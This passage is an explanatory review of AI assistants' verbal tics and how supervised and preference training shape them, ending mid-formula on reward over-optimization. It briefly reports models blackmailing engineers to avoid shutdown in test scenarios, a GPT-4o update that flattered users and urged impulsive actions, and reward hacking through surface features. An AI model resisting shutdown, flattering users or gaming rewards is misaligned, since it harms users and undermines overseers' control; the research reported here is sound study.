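# Verbal tells of AI assistants as evidence of how feedback training shaped them

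## What counts as a verbal tell, and how assistants are trained

People who read a lot of prose by AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude come to recognise it by its verbal tells. Some tells are single words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT used more than human authors did in scientific abstracts. Other tells are sentence patterns, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", an example from Boggia (2026), *Artificial Epanorthosis*. Tells can also be social habits, such as praising a user's question as a great one when it is only about how long to boil an egg.

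A verbal habit becomes a *tell* when someone treats it as evidence of something else, most often that a machine wrote the text. Some people go further and infer that the habit came from training the assistant on people's approval, or that it points to an underlying fault. To judge either claim, a reader needs to know what counts as a habit and how developers train assistants.

### What makes an expression a tic

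Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a verbal tic as a "recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". One instance is never enough, since an observer has to see the pattern across comparable conversations or repeatedly within a long one. The observer also has to judge what each passage called for. The review covers models from eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and draws on 64 sources, 28 of them forum threads, posts and personal reviews. Wu and colleagues collected no model outputs of their own, so they supply a vocabulary and a method and leave the counting to others. Their seven categories, in condensed form, each come with a question about context:

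| Category | What it looks like | What to ask before calling it a tic |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | Frequent "delve" or "intricate" | Is the word commoner than in human writing of the same genre? Does it draw a distinction the sentence needs? |
| Stock framing | The same openings, summaries and offers of more help | Does the frame help the reader, or return whatever the task? |
| Rhetorical template | Formulaic contrasts, inflated significance, a fixed paragraph rhythm | Does the structure move the argument on? |
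| Praise and validation | Routine approval of a question or plan | Is the praise in proportion? Did the model assess the claim? |
| Canned empathy | The same reassurance for different troubles | Does it address the particulars? |
| Local repetition | Repeated clauses, passages or explanations | Does the repeat teach or summarise, or does it get in the way? |
| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, headings, caveats, restatements | How much relevant information does the reader get for the effort? |

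The right-hand column is there because a count alone can't show whether a phrase is a tell. A chapter on kidneys has to keep using the word "nephron", and reassurance may be what a bereaved person needs. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) make this point about the corrective contrast, which exists in both Mandarin and English. Their example is a sentence about a slow computer, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". Depending on context, the same sentence can rule out a real suspicion (the user has just reported that a faster processor changed nothing), reject an idea no one held (nobody has mentioned the processor), or repeat a point (the answer has already ruled the processor out). Peng and colleagues label a use substantive if it settles something still open, optional if it is correct but unneeded, and defective if it rejects something true or attributes a view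 to someone who does not hold it.

Ordinary grammar is especially easy to mistake for a verbal tell when it is judged by frequency. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes "rather than" as a construction with established uses in English, although readers now list it among the marks of machine writing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins so often, gives a smaller example. The investigators also looked at other creatures and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

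A count also needs a human baseline, which varies widely by genre. Boggia measured emphatic contrasts in texts from three sizes of Claude and in human writing. The human rate ranged from 1.2 per ten thousand words in encyclopedic prose to 17.2 in argumentative essays. The models used more emphatic contrasts than humans in oratory (33.5 against 14.9) but fewer in informal question-and-answer writing (1.3 against 8.2). Pooling the genres would have hidden both differences. These differences are uncertain, because Boggia ran seven tests and concedes that neither result would remain statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The oratory comparison also doesn't control for period, since the human speeches include addresses by Lincoln and Jefferson.

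Wu and colleagues turn the distinction between frequent and needless into two measures. For a given model, language and kind of task, *incidence* is the share of answers in which the pattern occurs at all, and *unwarranted incidence* is the share in which annotators judge at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate:

$$I = \frac{\text{answers containing the pattern}}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad U = \frac{\text{answers with a needless use of it}}{\text{all answers}}$$

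Suppose 40 answers in 100 contain a corrective contrast, and annotators find a needless one in 15 of those 40. Then $I$ is 0.40 and $U$ is 0.15. Banning the construction would bring both to zero, but it would also remove the contrasts from the 25 answers where every use served a purpose.

The rest of the framework guards against simpler errors. Researchers should look for candidate patterns in one sample and test them in another, compare answers with human texts of similar register and purpose, and report the length of answers, because a longer answer gives any pattern more chances to appear. They should also record the exact model and the date, because a developer can change a model without renaming it. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version less prone to repetition.

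The scheme's weak point is that $U$ is only as reliable as the annotator's judgement of need. When two people labelled candidate contrasts in an Italian sample for Boggia, their agreement was 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues ask researchers to publish such figures. They present their measures as a protocol for future work and do not claim to have validated it.

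Praise needs to be treated separately from other verbal tells because it resembles *sycophancy*, which is more serious. Sycophancy is unsupported agreement, praise or validation of the user. A model can be sycophantic once, in fresh words, without using a verbal tic. It can also open with a stock compliment and then explain that the user's premise is false. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, codes praise for a statement separately from confirmation of it, partly because earlier work suggests that flattery and agreement may come from distinct mechanisms inside a model. An opening compliment is therefore weak evidence that the model will agree with the user's claim.

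### How developers make an assistant

An assistant starts as a *base model*, a network that developers train on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, a base model may answer it or produce more questions, as a web page might. One of the best-documented examples is Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of this initial training, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. Even a base model may therefore have been trained on some text written in the manner of an assistant.

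Everything after that is called post-training, and it usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty update, describes these answers as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". When an existing model writes the answers, the new model can pick up its verbal habits.

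Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, and for many requests nobody could say in advance what the ideal answer is. The standard training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), therefore relies on comparisons. As Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes it, crowdworkers choose between two outputs from a model. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would prefer and express that prediction as a score. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes trial answers, called *rollouts*, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score covers the whole answer and doesn't show which features raised it. If raters slightly prefer answers with a certain turn of phrase, the reward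 model can learn that preference, and the updates will then make such answers more likely.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but no reward model. Methods of this family adjust the assistant directly on the preference data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF and DPO are both forms of *preference training*.

A model can also judge the answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) described a two-phase training method based on a list of written principles. In the first phase, a model criticised and revised its own answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the revisions. In the second, a model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a preference model on its judgments and used that preference model as the source of reward. Humans wrote the principles but labelled none of the harmful outputs.

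Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. These checks don't score prose style, so this stage is a useful contrast with the others. But the reinforcement-learning stage isn't always limited to such tasks. Ettinger and colleagues also used prompts from areas without a simple check, including general chat.

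The dispute over what causes tics is about which of these stages they come from, those that use imitation or those that use feedback. In initial training and SFT, the model learns to imitate existing text. In preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, feedback moves it towards whatever scored well or won a comparison. To explain a tic, researchers would look at the prose the model copied if the tic came from imitation, and at the judge if it came from feedback.

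Real training pipelines blur this distinction. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data for Olmo 3. In one batch of 125,000 pairs, the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, was always labelled the winner over the answer from a far smaller sibling, Qwen3-0.6B. In another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the winner and the loser. No human rated either batch, and in the first, any phrase that the large model uses more than the small one appears mostly in winning answers. Training on those pairs is a form of feedback training, but it comes close to imitating the larger model. Feedback can also shape SFT, because developers sometimes reuse rewarded answers as SFT examples, a loop that OpenAI describes in the goblin case.

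The order of the stages also varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage, while one branch of Olmo 3 skipped SFT and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of everything the developer did in between, and cannot by itself isolate the effect of the preference stage.

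### Three claims that travel together

Complaints about machine prose tend to merge three claims that each need their own evidence: that a verbal habit exists, that feedback training caused it, and that it indicates misalignment.

An assistant might open a third of its answers by praising the question. Comparing it with human helpers doing similar work, and judging when the praise was deserved, would establish that the habit exists, but feedback might not have caused it. The people who wrote the SFT examples may have liked to begin that way, and the model may have copied them while the raters were indifferent. Juzek and Ward list other possible causes of the overuse of words, including the original training text, the choice of algorithm, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. Boggia attributes the corrective contrast mainly to promotional prose in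 the training data and to RLHF, but admits that this is an inference, because the measurements compare finished models with people and never a base model with an assistant.

Suppose the raters did slightly favour the praise, and reinforcement learning amplified the preference. Feedback would then have caused the habit, but the claim of misalignment could still be false. The developer may have wanted a friendly opening, and users may enjoy it or skip it. In the next sentence, the assistant may correct the user's mistake as firmly as it would have without the compliment.

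Misalignment can also arise where feedback is not the main cause, and Anthropic has published an example much more serious than a verbal tell. In fictional test scenarios, some of its models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes two explanations the company considered. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from the pretrained model and post-training did too little to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the pretrained model was largely responsible, partly because a scaled-down version of the post-training, run on a smaller model, reduced the behaviour only slightly.

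In other cases all three claims have support at once. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, all behavior that OpenAI's published rules discourage. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Counting opening compliments would have captured very little of the problem, because the problem was what the model endorsed.

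The strength of the third claim depends on what "misalignment" means. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) call lexical overuse "a sort of misalignment", meaning that a model is misaligned with any group whose opinions, values or expectations its output does not match. On that definition, the third claim follows almost automatically from any tic that annoys readers, and the same model can be aligned with the raters who preferred its words but misaligned with customers who are tired of them. People who treat a tic as a warning are concerned with misalignment in a stronger sense, a lasting gap between what a model pursues or does and what its developers or users intend, and overuse of "delve" is very weak evidence of such a gap.

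Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the statement of principles it now uses in training, still gives a reason to take the stronger claim seriously. It holds that teaching a model even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. For example, a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. If that is right, a reward that produced a verbal tic could have changed more than the model's wording. Anthropic offers this as its present understanding, and the example is hypothetical. Testing the idea on a real tic would mean measuring behaviour in which the phrase never appears.

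## What the text of deployed assistants shows

The claim that verbal habits exist is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can count words in texts written before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Scientific abstracts work well for this because there are millions of them and each has a date.

### Counting excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined 15.1 million English-language biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in the PubMed database. They adapted a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare the number of deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

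Kobak and colleagues calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word at least once. They projected the word's 2024 share from its 2021 and 2022 shares, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. For example, if a word appears in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022, it is rising one point a year, so its expected share for 2024 is 13%. If a word's share was falling, they used its 2022 share as the projection, which keeps the estimated excess small.

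They then compared the observed share, $f$, with the expected share, $e$, in two ways. The ratio $f/e$ highlights increases in rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. The gap $f - e$ is more useful for common words. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more of the 2024 abstracts than expected. If assistants account for that whole excess, they were used in at least 5.2% of all abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because the gap misses assisted abstracts that don't contain "potential" and those whose authors would have used the word anyway.

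Combining words raises the lower bound. A set of 291 rare style words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial", "notably" and "within", gave 13.4. The study's main estimate, the average of the two, is that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

The method detects any sudden change in vocabulary, so the case for blaming assistants depends on what kind of words became more common. Between 2013 and 2019, no word had a gap above one point. Many did during the COVID pandemic, but nearly all of them were topical, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The excess words of 2024 were almost all style words. Kobak and colleagues counted 379 of them, two-thirds of them verbs, and their list includes "delve" and "intricate", which were also on Juzek and Ward's earlier list. A new disease or research trend is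 unlikely to explain why "showcasing" appeared ten times as often as expected.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows how much the simple gap can miss. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that the observed share is a mixture. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers written with some help from a model, and $a$ the share of those assisted papers that contain the word. Then

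$$f = (1-\beta)\,e + \beta a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{f-e}{a-e} \;\ge\; \frac{f-e}{1-e}.$$

Nobody can observe $a$ directly, but it cannot exceed 1, and substituting 1 gives the bound on the right. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts from December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Dividing the gap of 0.17 by 1 − 0.33 gives 0.25, so at least a quarter of the abstracts had help from a model.

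Holzwarth and colleagues then tried many sets of marker words and kept the one with the highest reliable bound. In the best sets, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so $a$ is close to 1 and they treat the bound as an estimate of $\beta$. Across 1.2 million open-access papers, they estimated that 31% of abstracts were assisted in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. The December figure for full papers was 89%, but one edited paragraph anywhere in a paper can be enough for it to count as assisted. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

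They tested the procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two points. But the simulation supplied the correct human word frequencies, which are the most doubtful input in practice. The real estimate for 2025 depends on extending the 2018–2022 trend by three years, which assumes that people's own vocabulary would have continued to follow it.

### When people adopt the words

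Assistants may already have changed the words people use. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (first posted in 2024, revised in July 2026), studied speech, where nobody can paste in an assistant's sentence. They analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts using synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison series it should not have affected. They also ran an experiment with 496 people. Both suggest that speakers adopt words that ChatGPT uses unusually often.

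If writers do the same, the projected human share $e$ is too low, and some of the excess that researchers attribute to assistants comes from people who have picked up the style. Some authors now avoid words that readers associate with ChatGPT, which has the opposite effect. Holzwarth and colleagues say they can't tell which effect is stronger. They expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, and note that their estimates are in line with surveys, including one from mid-2025 by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing.

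The problem is worse for anyone who collects a new human baseline today, because human prose from 2026 may include passages written by a model and passages by people who have picked up a model's habits. An assistant compared with that baseline could appear to have lost a tic when in fact people had gained it. Text from before ChatGPT is therefore the safer comparison, although it fits new topics less well each year.

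### Judging a single text

Kobak and colleagues warn that their analysis works on whole collections and cannot identify which abstracts a model helped to write. For example, if 68% of abstracts from December 2025 were assisted, the mixture equation implies that the word "these" appears in about 58% of assisted abstracts and 33% of the rest. Finding "these" in an abstract therefore raises the chance that it was assisted only from 68% to 79%, and not finding it lowers the chance only to 57%.

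Rare words can be much stronger evidence. In 2024, "delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts 28 times as often as projected. If the projection was right, at most one in 28 of the abstracts containing the word were unassisted, so it was a good sign that a model had been involved. The inference is weaker for other genres, where people may have used the word more often to begin with, and for later years, when writers may have learned to delete it or started using it themselves. The word's absence is almost no evidence that an abstract was unassisted, because most assisted abstracts didn't contain it either.

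Pooling many marker words helps estimate AI use across a collection of texts, but it makes judgments about a single text less reliable. Holzwarth and colleagues used a set of 251 words to compare countries, and 83% of full papers already contained at least one of them in 2022. Anyone who treated one of these words as proof of AI use would have been wrong about nearly every paper they flagged that year.

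Even when a marker word does come from a model, the model may have written the whole paragraph, translated it, or fixed its grammar. In countries where most people are not native English speakers, the share of papers with a marker word rose from 79% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, almost level with the 96% in English-speaking countries. An estimated 72% of papers from the non-native countries were assisted in 2025, compared with 37% from the English-speaking ones. Researchers who write in a second language have an obvious reason to seek help with their English. Kobak and colleagues add that native speakers may use models just as often but notice the unnatural words and remove them. If so, checking for marker words would mostly catch authors who lack the confidence to overrule the assistant.

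### Grammar and register

Published papers show an assistant's habits only after authors have decided what to keep. To study assistants more directly, linguists ask them to continue or rewrite human texts, then count grammatical features in the results.

Reinhart and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave models 500 words of human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the results. Models tuned to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as the ending of "The committee met on Monday, raising fresh doubts about the plan", two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation". GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human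 rate. A classifier asked whether a person or one of six models had written a passage was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

Other comparisons describe similar prose. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports a dense style full of nouns, nominalisations and adjectives. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by models had half as many pronouns as essays by human participants, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. The shift persisted when models were asked to make only minimal edits to a person's text. They still cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, whereas human editors typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds more negations and adverbial clauses in scientific prose after models paraphrase it.

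A list of features is hard to interpret because many of them rise and fall together. Past tenses and third-person pronouns, for instance, are common in stories and rare in contracts. The linguist Douglas Biber used such patterns to reduce 67 features of English to six dimensions, including how narrative a text is and how much it relies on the situation to make its references clear. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček applied this scheme to 16 models in English, and a similar eight-dimension scheme to Czech. They split each human text in two, gave a model the first 500 words, and compared its continuation with the human one.

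Since people's style also drifts as they write, Milička and colleagues measured how much the second part of each human text differed from the first. They divided each model's average difference from the human continuation by the standard error of that drift. A score near zero on a dimension means the model stayed close to the human continuation on average.

Most models differed from the human writers in the same ways. In English, their text was more informational and less "involved" (Biber's term for the personal, interactive style of conversation). It also spelled out its references more than the human text did, but was about as narrative. In fiction, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 differed considerably from the same model in text-completion mode, while in press and academic writing the two were nearly the same. Models from the same company often did not resemble each other, and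 the temperature setting made no systematic difference.

The departures were much larger in Czech. The best model there, Claude 3 Opus, scored near 40 overall, only slightly better than the worst models in English. Milička and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of Czech in the training data, which is plausible, but the two scores are not on quite the same scale. The Czech score combines eight dimensions and the English one six. Corpus size also affects the scores, because a standard error shrinks as a corpus grows.

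*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models in five registers and found that none produced a human-like distribution of linguistic features, even with up to three human examples to follow. This is evidence against the objection that the models simply had not understood what style the researchers wanted. The models' ranking for human-likeness also changed from one register to another, so a claim that one assistant writes more like a person than another needs to specify the kind of writing.

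### Harder reading, and changes between releases

During 2026 users began to complain of a different fault, that assistants had become hard to understand. These anecdotes show that somebody noticed a pattern, but not how often it occurs or how many answers irritated no one. The review by Wu and colleagues draws heavily on such reports.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) partly tested the complaint in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They collected chats, coding sessions and student-style essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the 2026 frontier, and counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading.

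| Construction | Example from a model | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | The reader must hold the noun in mind until its verb arrives |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The word has to be reinterpreted as another part of speech |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject does not fit the verb's usual meaning |
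| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | Many words separate the subject from its verb |

They also counted pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a large reference collection. All nine recent models used more such pairs than human writers did, and more often used verbs for living things with inanimate subjects. Most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" in conversation.

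Clark and colleagues compared the chats with film and television subtitles, and the coding sessions with posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Because these human texts were an imperfect match, the researchers also compared different wordings of the same content, using a translation system to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a construction became rarer after translation, the model had used it where a more ordinary wording was available. Most of the difficult constructions did become rarer. Some of the drop could have occurred because machine translation tends to make the phrasing of any text more common. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the same treatment changed the output of two older Llama models very little.

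No one read the texts for this study, so it counts likely causes of difficulty but doesn't measure difficulty. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring it in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*. They trained a model on eye-tracking records to predict how long people look at each word, then applied it to 496 news articles and to rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models Clark and colleagues tested. The predicted time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds, but the predicted time for a whole article fell from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds because the rewrites were slightly shorter.

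A difference of 3.5 milliseconds is small beside the predictor's typical error of about 15 milliseconds per word on a new passage. Averaging over hundreds of articles reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. The predictor was trained only on data from people reading human prose, including newspaper articles and an Agatha Christie novel, and nobody has tested it on people reading an assistant's text. On this evidence, the rewrites take about as long to read as the originals.

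The two studies' findings on predictability also seem to conflict, but both can be true. Clark and colleagues found the wording of recent models more surprising than its back-translation, whereas Cekini and colleagues found the rewrites 6.5% less surprising than the human articles. Clark and colleagues measured surprise with a model that uses only three words at a time, which rates odd local combinations such as "calendar it" as surprising. Cekini and colleagues used a neural network that uses more of the preceding text, which may make a rare word easy to predict. The tasks also differed. A model restating the facts of a news story has less room for invention than one chatting for twelve turns, and Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in essays than in chats or coding sessions.

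The style of AI prose is also hard to describe because it changes quickly. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares two generations of models with news writing from two periods. The human writing was equally varied in grammar and vocabulary in both periods. The instruction-tuned models of 2025 wrote longer sentences than the older models, but those sentences were less varied and easier to parse. A year later, however, Clark and colleagues were counting constructions that make sentences harder to parse.

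Verbal tells can also change between two releases of one product. Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with its successor, Opus 5.5, on features linked to difficulty in chats, coding and essays. The newer model scored lower in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. The direction is consistent, but the chats and coding sessions started from just 15 prompts. Stacked nouns would have been a less reliable sign of Claude's writing by October 2026 than they were that summer.

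Lists of marker words go out of date more slowly for published research, because papers take months to appear and authors use many different models. Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of 2024's marker words were still more frequent in 2025 than before ChatGPT. The vocabulary of scientific papers therefore reflects several years of assistants and is a poor guide to how current ones write.

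### Why these counts do not identify the stage of training

Some of these comparisons do point towards post-training. In the tests by Reinhart and colleagues, base versions of Llama imitated human text better than the instruction-tuned versions. Milička and colleagues found the same in English, where the base model Llama 3.1 came closer to the human continuations than any other model they tried. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, particularly at leaving references as implicit as the human writers had.

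But the base models needed no instructions, whereas the assistants tended to treat the text as a problem to solve, so Milička and colleagues had to tell them to carry on in the same style. Such instructions can affect style a good deal. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the long instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, its style ended up closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under the short instruction, although no training took place between the two runs. Some of what users recognise as an assistant's voice may therefore come from text that the developer places before every conversation.

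Even a clean comparison would not show which stage of post-training produced the dense constructions. Clark and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning on maths and code, which involves no human taste. It rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone can follow the wording, and limits on length encourage short wording. Using a noun as a verb saves a phrase, and dropping "that" saves a word. Human raters, by contrast, have tended to favour longer answers. If this explanation is right, the dense constructions are evidence of training without human feedback rather than of approval-seeking.

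To test whether the mechanism could work, Clark and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording. The researchers varied the reward's penalty on length and a second penalty on drifting from the model's original behaviour. With neither penalty, separate runs ended up using the short form anywhere from never to always. With any penalty on length and none on drift, every run settled on the short form almost without exception, unlike people, who tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict and leave it out elsewhere. With the drift penalty, the model still moved towards the short forms, but more gradually.

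The habit spread to phrases that had not been part of the training, such as "sure that" and "so that". It spread much less to unrelated grammar. Of four other constructions with a shorter and a longer form, only the genitive shifted, and only when nothing discouraged drift. The experiment shows that pressure on length can make a model drop optional words in places where nobody trained it to, but not that the same pressure produced the stacked nouns or the circular conversations. Clark and colleagues could test that only by following a frontier model through its post-training.

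## How a small preference can become a strong habit

Preference training can turn a faint preference for a certain phrase, among judges comparing two answers, into a habit that users notice. The standard theory of RLHF predicts how strong the habit will be, using one formula for how judges choose and another for how the model responds to training.

### From a preference to a score

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a score $r$, and that a judge's choice between answers $a$ and $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

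$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Conversely, if judges prefer $a$ with probability $P$, its lead is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Developers fit a reward model by looking for the scores that make the judges' recorded choices most likely. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the differences between those scores.

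### From a score to a habit

During reinforcement learning, the assistant has to earn high scores without moving too far from a *reference model*, usually the SFT version it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this objective as the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. A small $\beta$ makes moving cheap. If the assistant could adopt any probabilities at all, the best ones for a given prompt would be

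$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

DPO aims for the same optimum, so the rest of the argument covers both methods.

Now let every answer with a certain phrase earn a constant bonus $d$, and let the answers be otherwise alike, meaning that without the bonus the two groups would have the same spread of scores. The bonus multiplies the weight of each answer with the phrase by $e^{d/\beta}$. Adding up the weights in each group and dividing one total by the other cancels everything else. If a share $s$ of the reference model's answers contain the phrase, the optimal share $s^*$ satisfies

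$$\frac{s^*}{1-s^*} = \frac{s}{1-s}\; e^{d/\beta} = \frac{s}{1-s}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The last step uses $d = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, from the Bradley–Terry model. Training raises the judges' odds to the power $1/\beta$, which is the tenth power when $\beta$ is 0.1, so a slight preference can have a large effect.

For example, if judges prefer the phrase 52.4% of the time, their odds are 0.524/0.476, or about 1.10, and $d$ is about 0.096.

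| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share if the reference model uses the phrase in 1% of answers | Share if it uses it in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% | 93% |

These figures are illustrative and don't predict how training would affect any real phrase. The 52.4% comes from an experiment that tested a group of words together, so it can't be attributed to any single word. Real training also stops short of the optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that developers fit reward models to a finite number of comparisons, and that the assistant's capacity and the available computing power limit how close it can get to the optimum.

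The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving $\beta$. Some developers use very weak penalties or none. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give 0.001 as an example of a low setting and note that it leaves effectively one solution. The reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 has no KL penalty, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. If a phrase earned a bonus in such a stage, its growth would depend mainly on how long training ran.

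The assumption that answers are "otherwise alike" is also doubtful, since a phrase can suit some answers and spoil others. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that covers any feature an answer either has or lacks. The feature becomes more common if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the reference model's answers that have it than among those that don't. This average gives extra weight to the best answers in each group. If, in 95 of every 100 answers that contain a phrase, judges prefer the phrase 55% of the time, and in the other five only 1% of the time, the overall preference is again about 52%. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds rise about sevenfold instead of 2.6-fold, because training discards the five bad uses and makes the rest more common. A phrase can therefore become much more common while a smaller proportion of its uses are needless.

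Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward differences predict whether sycophancy rises or falls. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the theory's prediction of direction, but not the sizes in the table. Agreeing with a falsehood is also a different kind of feature from a favourite word.

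In the basic example, the habit developed without any error. The judges slightly preferred the phrase, the reward model measured that preference correctly, and the assistant responded as the formula predicts. Four other mechanisms could create or strengthen a habit.

### A surface feature that stands in for quality

A reward model can give a bonus to a phrase even if judges are indifferent to it. The phrase must appear more often in winning answers for some other reason. Perhaps careful answers tend to contain "crucial", and judges chose them for the care. The word must also be easier for the reward model to detect than the care. During reinforcement learning, the assistant can then get the bonus by adding the word without answering carefully.

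Taken far enough, this becomes *reward over-optimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the classic experiment. Measuring true quality with people at every step would be expensive, so the researchers appointed one fixed reward model as the "gold" judge in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimized an assistant against those imitations, and tracked the gold score along the way. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $x$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning is

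$$R(x) = x\,(A - B\ln x),$$

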